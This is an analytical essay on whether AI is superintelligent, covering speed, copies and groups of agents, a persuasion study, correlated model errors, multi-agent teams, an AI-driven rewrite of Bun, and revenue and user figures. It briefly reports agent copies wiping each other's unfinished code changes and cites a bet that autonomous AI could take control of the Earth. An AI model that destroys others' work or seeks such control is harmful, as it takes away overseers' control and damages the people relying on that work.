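Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. Several users praised it for mathematics, including one who finished a project with it after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. At Every, a media company with a team of 30, nobody who tried the model switched to it, and the team thought its writing had got worse. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make its new models pleasant to work with. User reactions are a rough guide, since people with complaints may be more likely to post. But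 GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so two models can match on a combined measure and still seem very different to their users.

### Is superintelligence already here?

The economics writer Noah Smith goes further than Brockman or Huang. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he argues that AI has already passed human level. His argument has roughly these steps:

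1. A hundred years ago, people would have counted fast calculation and memorisation as part of intelligence.
2. Computers then far surpassed us at both, and we stopped calling them intelligence because machines that had them were so narrow.
3. AI has now added fairly good reasoning, language and pattern-matching.
4. Fairly good reasoning with a computer's speed and memory is beyond any human.

The history of calculation and memorisation is entirely about machine speed and memory, which also lift the combination of abilities above people. Smith's argument requires AI only to roughly match people in reasoning, language and pattern-matching, where it used to lag. One could accept his argument without believing that AI reasons better than an ordinary professional.

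The combination can do things that no person can. The physicist who complained about catastrophic forgetting also asks GPT whether a concept from his field exists in others, and gets a list of the names under which other disciplines have reinvented it. No scientist has time to read all those fields. Still, a jagged system doesn't meet Nick Bostrom's standard definition of superintelligence, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, which requires an intellect to greatly exceed people "in virtually all domains of interest". Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI, for systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below people in others, fits Smith's examples better.

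Smith himself lists permanent autonomy and long-term memory among the things AI still lacks, in a version of the essay that Asia Times reprinted. He bets that if AI had these, along with capable robots and a fully automated AI supply chain, it could take control of the Earth today. So "memory" has two meanings in his argument. The models have superhuman recall of what they learned in training, but they are much less able than a person to build on last month's experience.

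Speed and recall also contribute in different ways. A model slowed to a human pace would finish far less work in a day, but it would give the same answers and get the same score on any test without a time limit. Many of its answers would change if it lost most of what it had learned in training.

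## Speed, copies and groups

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways in which a system could greatly exceed people:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects. As a whole, it vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
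- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

The wording for speed follows Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, and the wording for quality follows Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. Both are reference entries on the Effective Altruism Forum.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about the book, compares the three forms to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones. It also considers looking up a fact online, which someone running at ten times normal speed would do in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find the fact only a little sooner than one. A group needs work that it can divide, and its members lose time talking to one another. But they may know things that a single fast mind does not. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others,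 for instance if a very fast mind used its extra time to design a smarter one.

### Taking apart the "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Each instance would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. Millions of instances would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. He thought this could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

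The phrase combines ability per instance, speed and number of instances. If each instance can do a job as well as a person, multiplying number by speed gives the amount of work in human terms. Very different countries can have the same total:

| Instances | Speed | Equivalent number of people | Time for a line of thought that takes a person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | human | 10 million | 1 year |
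| 1 million | 10 times human | 10 million | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 | 100 times human | 10 million | 4 days |

Instances also don't sleep. Counting all 168 hours of the week against a 40-hour job, each row would equal 42 million full-time workers.

The total doesn't show how able each worker is. A million fast instances with the ability of an average school leaver would also do the work of ten million people, but at a school leaver's level. If each instance were only slightly smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, the country would have enormous speed and numbers without being a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

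Amodei himself says that the physical world or other software may slow the instances down. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts diminishing returns from putting a million Einsteins on a single project, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. But if everyone is waiting for the one colleague who understands some part of the project, an AI team can copy that colleague, memories included, which a human team can't do.

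Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about whether more geniuses would mean more discoveries. One, citing four lists of major advances, claimed that the number of scientists had risen at least a thousandfold since 1800 while the number of significant advances had stayed about the same. A researcher who works on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment was simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable one required stacking several flawless sheets and then destroying the surface underneath. The count is weak evidence, since a list of great discoveries may include only so many per century. But if the graphene researcher is right, raising the ability of each AI instance should help science more than adding copies.

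### Persuasion with the speed taken away

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually direct measure of how much of an AI's lead in persuasion comes from speed. The paper reports four preregistered studies, for which the researchers published their plans before collecting data, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

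In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

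| Human persuaders | Number | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human side was strong. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Prizes were up to £1,000. Across the first two studies, none of the 275 individual human persuaders clearly beat the AI average.

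In the second study, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see both how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

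In the fourth study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence gap is more reliable. The sums were also small, participants had only just been given the money, and the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces in a text chat.

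The effects mostly faded. At follow-up, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

In the first study, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take almost nine minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply in the second study, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

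Speed and volume together account for about all of the AI's lead over the best human group. The experiment can't separate their effects because it changed both at once. Separating them would require testing two more versions of the AI, one that sent short messages instantly and one that sent long messages slowly.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of checkable claims. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed, and across 13 groups of persuaders the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. But the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI while making only about five claims per conversation, an estimate based on the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. If the trend between the slowed and full-speed AI had also applied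 to the debaters, the slowed AI should have beaten them by three points or more. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

Whether the slowed AI was a fair opponent depends on what the test is for. The tie is the better measure of skill at arguing if both sides should work under the same limits, as in an essay competition where everyone has the same word limit. The match still wasn't quite equal. The AI's 92 seconds were an added delay, which it could have used to draft ten replies and pick the best. But people stayed longer with the slowed AI, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280.

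A prediction of what will happen when a political campaign puts an AI on a messaging app should include the AI's speed, because the campaign won't slow it down. But the study's rules also slowed the people down. They couldn't paste in text, which kept AI-written messages out, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner can paste in prepared paragraphs. In a spoken debate, where people manage about 150 words a minute, the AI might lose much of its advantage in volume.

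### When copies add up

One way to use many copies is to let them vote. If 11 voters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least six are right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{11-k}\approx 92\%$$

If 11 voters who are each right 70% of the time all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time. Most real cases lie between this and fully independent mistakes. If every voter shares a misconception about 20% of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, each voter is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of 11 is right about 80% of the time. A million voters would do no better, because they would all still be wrong about the same 20% of questions. Voting also lowers accuracy when most voters are usually wrong. With 11 independent voters who are each right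 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

Measurements suggest that language models share many misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A reliable way to check answers would have made extra copies far more useful, as it does with repeated attempts by one system.

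Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known link, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Copies of one model share all their weights, and chance variation in their output probably makes their errors only partly independent.

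In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the forecasts are equally good and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging three forecasts shrinks the error by about 8% when $\rho$ is 0.77 and by about 32% when it is 0.2. The contrast with people may be exaggerated, since the human range comes from earlier research that may have used quite different questions. Some correlation is also expected among sensible forecasters, because they all miss in the same direction when an event with a 10% chance happens.

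Copies can also divide a job instead of all doing the same one. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from $N$ workers when a share $p$ of the job can be done in parallel:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

If 90% of a job can be done in parallel, 1,000 copies finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one. Adding more copies can never make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes as long as before. A single instance running ten times as fast would finish slightly sooner than the 1,000 copies, as long as the remaining 10% is thinking and not waiting for a chemical reaction. This limit applies to finishing one fixed job sooner, but 1,000 copies can still do 1,000 unrelated jobs in the time one copy needs for one.

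### Teams of agents against one agent

Agents that work together also have to communicate, which neither the voting formula nor Amdahl's law takes into account. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms (for example, 72% instead of 40%). On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

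Mistakes multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, but by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks.

Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using about 7,950 customer service conversations with simulated customers of airlines, shops and telephone companies. The team of agents did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. It also did worse in the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain. With no budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

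However, Yang and Shi disclose a serious fault in their team. The planning agent never saw the tool descriptions, and the agent that had the tools carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. A human manager in that position would probably do badly too. In one comparison, a tie also became a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played the customer. The study supports the claim that a badly designed team can be much worse than one agent more strongly than the claim that customer service doesn't suit teams.

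Teams of agents often seem better than single agents because they do more computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same amount of text for thinking, on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent matched or beat five kinds of team unless something interfered with its use of the material it was given. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) built teams out of copies of one model. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose as the team grew, then dropped sharply. Extra copies did less harm on knowledge tasks. Teams of small models never beat a single copy of the same model.

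### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator had copies of Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The original had 535,496 lines of code. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, and estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

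The copies interfered with one another's work at first. Within about two minutes, one had set aside everyone's unfinished changes, another had brought them back, and a third had wiped them. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work into four separate areas with 16 copies of Claude in each. One copy wrote each piece of code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong. They caught serious bugs, such as a piece of memory that the program would have released twice. Copies of one model can therefore catch some of each other's mistakes if they have different information and different jobs.

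The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that writing the code took about two days, after which nothing worked. Fixing some 1,600 compilation errors took roughly another 12 hours, and most of the remaining time went on making the code behave like the original. Even if unlimited copies had written the code instantly, the project would have taken about nine days.

This was close to an ideal job for copies. The old program showed what each of its 1,448 files had to do, and Bun already had tests with a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Sumner also spent three hours planning with Claude and watched over the workflows for most of the 11 days, correcting the process when it went wrong. The year of human work is his own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the result is in use. In a July 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon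 Willison reported finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If groups can do what no member can, perhaps companies have been a form of superintelligence for centuries. No one person could design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. Companies also pursue goals, such as profit, that can conflict with everyone else's. Some people take comfort from the comparison, since humanity has survived companies so far, while others conclude that companies need much tighter control.

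AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, accepts the comparison between companies and superintelligence only in a limited sense. Companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but they lack speed, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

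Simple statistics support the Einstein example. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A hundred times as many people therefore improve the best idea by only 1.4 standard deviations, and somebody still has to recognise it. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted over the internet on each of their moves.

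A reader who replied to AISafety.info on the forum LessWrong distinguished between minds that merely work in parallel and minds that someone has organised. The reader saw no reason why clever enough organisation of ordinary minds couldn't produce deeper or even faster thinking. This is plausible for depth, since scientists working together over generations have reached ideas that none of them could have reached alone. It is much harder to believe for speed, because a company made of people can't react to something new faster than a person can read about it.

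Bostrom's definition, though, rules out existing companies as collective superintelligences. A collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, so if companies count as cognitive systems, an existing company would have to vastly outperform itself to qualify, which is impossible. The definition still sets a demanding standard for groups of AI agents, which would have to outperform whole organisations and not just people working alone.

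### One person or an organisation

Suppose a group of agents checks a company's accounts in one day. A single auditor would need 60 working days, and a firm that put 30 auditors on the job would need three. The agents are 60 times as fast as the auditor and three times as fast as the firm. Anyone who can afford the agents could probably also hire a firm, so it is more useful to compare the agents with the firm, on both speed and price. A test of ability should instead compare one instance with one auditor.

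The same goes for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues matched one AI with one person per conversation, which is fair for comparing skill. But a campaign that wanted to reach a million voters would be choosing between many copies of the AI and an organisation of canvassers. It would have to compare their costs, how many people each could reach, and how long the effects lasted.

It can be hard to separate a group of agents from the organisation around it. The 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun followed rules Sumner had written with Claude, and relied on Bun's existing tests. Sumner compared the copies with a small team of engineers working without AI, but another company facing the same job today would more likely give its engineers agents.

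## Economic reach and what it measures

Suppose a developer serves a model to one person, who asks it one question a day and gets a right answer 90% of the time. The developer then opens the same model to a billion people, who ask similar questions at the same rate. The model still gets 90% of them right, so its ability on each task hasn't changed, but it now gives 900 million right answers and 100 million wrong ones every day.

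The total effect isn't a billion times larger, either. Help with her application letter may get the tenant the flat if no other applicant has it, but if they all do, the landlord receives a hundred excellent letters and still has one flat to let. Other effects appear only when there are many users. If one person got a false warning from the model that her bank was about to fail, she would move her savings and nobody else would notice, but if everyone got the same warning, the withdrawals could make the bank fail.

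The two cases in the thought experiment differ only in the model's economic reach (its users, revenue and share of work). A quick way to check a mixed claim is to ask whether it would still be true if the model had only one user. Altman's claim about ChatGPT's power would no longer be true.

### What the figures count

By its own count, OpenAI has more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. It gave that figure in September 2026 and again on 2 December, when it also reported more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google and Meta have each claimed a billion users for their assistants, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* says those figures are monthly. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones.

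A user count gives equal weight to someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays and someone who works with ChatGPT all day. It also doesn't show which model people use. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and gave subscribers the stronger Sol. About one user in twelve pays, so most of the 1.2 billion users have probably never used OpenAI's strongest model.

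Revenue figures vary more in quality. The press often quotes a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. But Mediasat, citing OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gives $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year. A growing company's run rate can be well above its recent revenue, but revenue would have to jump very suddenly to explain a gap this wide.

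A similar leak about Anthropic proved more accurate. In August, a source told Reuters that the company's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic then had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of roughly $17 billion for July to September, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. But a prospectus is still a better source than an anonymous tip, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one.

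Even an accurate revenue total doesn't show where the money comes from. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion. They averaged about $1.7 billion each, so a decision by one of them could change the total a great deal. Revenue also includes money from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage rules, which it estimated at 5% to 7% of this year's revenue.

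In a US Census Bureau survey, 22% of American firms reported using AI in July 2026. This figure counts a bakery the same as a car maker, and a firm that uses AI for one newsletter the same as one that uses it in every department. The share is far higher among large companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. That may still be shallow use, since $100,000 at a company with 10,000 employees is $10 per employee.

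The share of work done by AI would be the most informative measure, but nobody records it for the whole economy. A rough estimate can start from Anthropic's claim, relayed in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Revenue of $68 billion a year is 0.17% of that, but AI is cheap. In Mercor's accounting study, Claude would have done the work at an eighteenth of the human cost if the accountants had made no mistakes. If AI did everything at that ratio, $68 billion would buy work worth $1.2 trillion, or about 3% of the $40 trillion. The ratio comes from four narrow scenarios, so the 3% is only an illustration of how much revenue can understate the amount of work when the price is low.

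### Able models, small effects

Benchmark scores have soared while AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in American statistics, which Barton calls "a trillion-dollar paradox". Arithmetic explains part of the paradox. If 22% of the economy used AI and became 5% more productive, the whole economy would become 1.1% more productive. Spread over four years, that is less than 0.3% a year, which is easy to miss because productivity statistics move by more than that for other reasons. National accounts also mostly leave out the benefit of free services, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing.

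*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. That unchanged share could hide some progress, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 5% would answer "yes" both times. Competition can also lead firms to pass savings on to customers, which helps the economy without raising profits.

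Programming shows most clearly where the gains are lost. In a study of one firm, He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Pull requests measure activity, so this could mean twice as much useful software or the same amount split into smaller changes. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

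Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up when only part of a job gets faster, shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose writing code makes up a share $p$ of the work behind each release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, then

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/2.8} = 1.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 36\%$$

The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with customers and getting approval. Even if writing the code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The calculation is crude, since 180% is the top of a range and activity isn't the same as speed, but the share it gives for coding is plausible.

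The downloads suggest that users' time is a bottleneck. People have only so much time to try new apps, and a better programming model doesn't give them more. Accountants in a real firm also have to talk to clients, which Mercor's accountants did not. Even a model that can close the books in ten minutes may have to wait days for a client to answer an email.

Some of these delays will shrink as firms reorganise. American factories began buying electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings around motors that had been good enough for decades.

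### Noah Smith on the unchanged world

Noah Smith thinks superintelligence has already arrived, yet daily life looks ordinary. In another essay at Noahpinion, he observes that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, while long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. He considers two explanations for this contrast.

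The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance and other frictions. The other, more radical explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. François Chollet compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already do many real-world tasks almost as well as the role of chance allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

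Chance limits how much intelligence can improve a forecast. One way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and expect 0.21, so more intelligence could improve the first forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01.

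Smith adds that in chaotic systems, more data may not help much either. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every day, measuring a thousand times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only ten days. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. Mathematics and programming are easier because the gaps are well behaved and answers can be checked.

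Both explanations may be right about different kinds of work. The software study fits bottlenecks, since AI sped up the coding but later stages limited the benefit. Diminishing returns fit the persuasion experiment, in which the AI was only as persuasive as coached debaters when it had to write as little and as slowly as they did. They don't fit mathematics, where an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture after people had failed to settle it for 87 years. The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If bottlenecks are the problem, today's models could still change a great deal as firms adapt, but if returns are diminishing, even much better models may not help with some jobs.

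Smith himself expects large gains even if AI never becomes much smarter than a person, and gives three reasons:

- **Copies.** The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more agents. Smith compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city.
- **Know-how that nobody has written down.** The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says no one at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. With cameras and sensors recording the work, AI could find and test such tricks quickly.
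- **"Cloud laws".** Some patterns may be too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for AI to use. Language is his example, since models write fluently although linguists never managed to reduce it to simple rules.

The argument about copies is the strongest, because copies already exist and do paid work. The argument about know-how is plausible, but each factory trial takes as long as the glass takes to cool, and a company has to let the AI spoil some glass. The case for cloud laws rests on a single success, and nobody knows whether economies or plasmas resemble language in this respect. All three arguments would hold for a model no smarter than a competent employee. If Smith is right, AI could have an enormous economic effect, but that effect wouldn't show whether AI is more intelligent than people.

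### Reach without much ability

Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, came with Windows, and in the early 2000s more than nine out of ten people on the web used it. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and didn't release version 7 until 2006, even though competitors offered tabs and better security. Most people stayed with the old browser for years because it was already on their computers. It was not the best browser despite its reach, and its reach was no evidence of intelligence.

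AI assistants can gain users in the same way. TVN24 reported that Meta AI had over a billion monthly users in autumn 2025. Meta puts the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where billions of people see it every day. It would probably have had many users even if its model were mediocre.

### Does revenue track ability?

There is a better case for revenue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pairs roughly a tenfold rise in revenue with 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ as revenue at two dates, that amounts to

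$$\text{gain in points} = 15 \times \log_{10}\frac{R_2}{R_1}$$

Anthropic's figures fit this well. Financial Express gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so revenue grew about ninefold and then about twelvefold. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) gives $1.382 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and revenue a year later was 12.3 times as high. By the formula, that increase equals 16 points, close to the 14 or 15 points the index's best score has been gaining each year.

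There are also good reasons to expect a connection. Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use its models, so they can spend less as soon as the models stop being useful. They test the models on their own work, with their own money, and no developer can train on the answers in advance. The Tribune reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Advertising can persuade a company to try a product, but it is unlikely to explain a ninefold increase in spending among companies that had already tried it.

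But two quantities that both rise every year will always seem to go together. The price of stamps and the score on the index would also fit a formula. A fairer test compares companies at the same time:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | over 1.2 billion weekly users | about 40 million customers |
| Latest stated quarterly revenue | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Index score of a recent top model | same as Anthropic's | same as OpenAI's |

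GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same score, although by the formula Anthropic's higher revenue should give it a 3.5-point lead. OpenAI has about 30 times as many users as Anthropic has customers, but a "customer" can be a business with thousands of users. The companies differ more in whom they sell to than in how able their models are.

The formula does no better over short periods. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects this slowdown to have been temporary. Under the formula, these growth rates would mean nearly six points of progress followed by two and a half. Uneven sales are a much more likely explanation than a sudden fall in progress of more than half.

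The most serious problem with using revenue to measure ability is that price and competition also affect revenue. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, which Diario Libre's *OpenAI anuncia que tiene más de 1,000 millones de usuarios activos* (2026) attributes to a fast-moving market that includes cheap Chinese models. The cut didn't change the model's ability, but people would have to use it five times as much to bring in the same revenue. That may happen, since Friar expects cheaper intelligence to make more tasks worth doing, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models. If a free model matched Claude, Anthropic's revenue could collapse even though Claude's ability hadn't changed.

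Customers pay for what they can't get more cheaply elsewhere, so a developer's revenue is better evidence of its lead over rivals than of the level of ability they have all reached. User numbers have the same weakness. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025 and just over 900 million in February 2026. Models improved rapidly in those months, but many of the improvements were in rival products, and Herald Business attributes the slowdown in ChatGPT's user growth to those rivals.

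### AGI as a hundred billion dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft once wrote a financial test of AGI into a contract. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights depended on when AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for lawyers. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on the test the companies agreed on in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

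The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both. The common shorthand, "AGI means $100 billion in profit", leaves out the charter's definition. The companies never published the agreement, and both accounts depend on The Information's reporting.

The test makes sense as a contract term because accountants can check a profit forecast more easily than a court can decide whether a machine is generally intelligent, and because the investors would have their money before OpenAI could cut Microsoft off. But it measures ability poorly. Apple earns around $100 billion a year, mostly from selling phones, while a system that could do every job on Earth would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. Profit can even fall because a company is doing well. Anthropic lost $104 billion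 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint, mainly because of accounting charges. These arose because its valuation had risen, which increased the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

Until October 2025, the contract let OpenAI alone declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). That month, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one.

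In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with dates, so the panel's verdict no longer mattered (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Greg Brockman seemed to confirm this in September, when reporters asked whether his talk of an "AGI era" was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

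## Authority and dependence inside institutions

An AI system in place of the expert panel in OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft would have had almost no users and no revenue, yet a single answer from it could have moved a great deal of money. Its power would have come from institutional embedding, which has four parts:

- authority to decide, which ranges from suggesting an answer to having the final word
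- access to data, and to the systems that carry decisions out
- trust, meaning how readily people accept the output without checking it
- the cost of doing without the system

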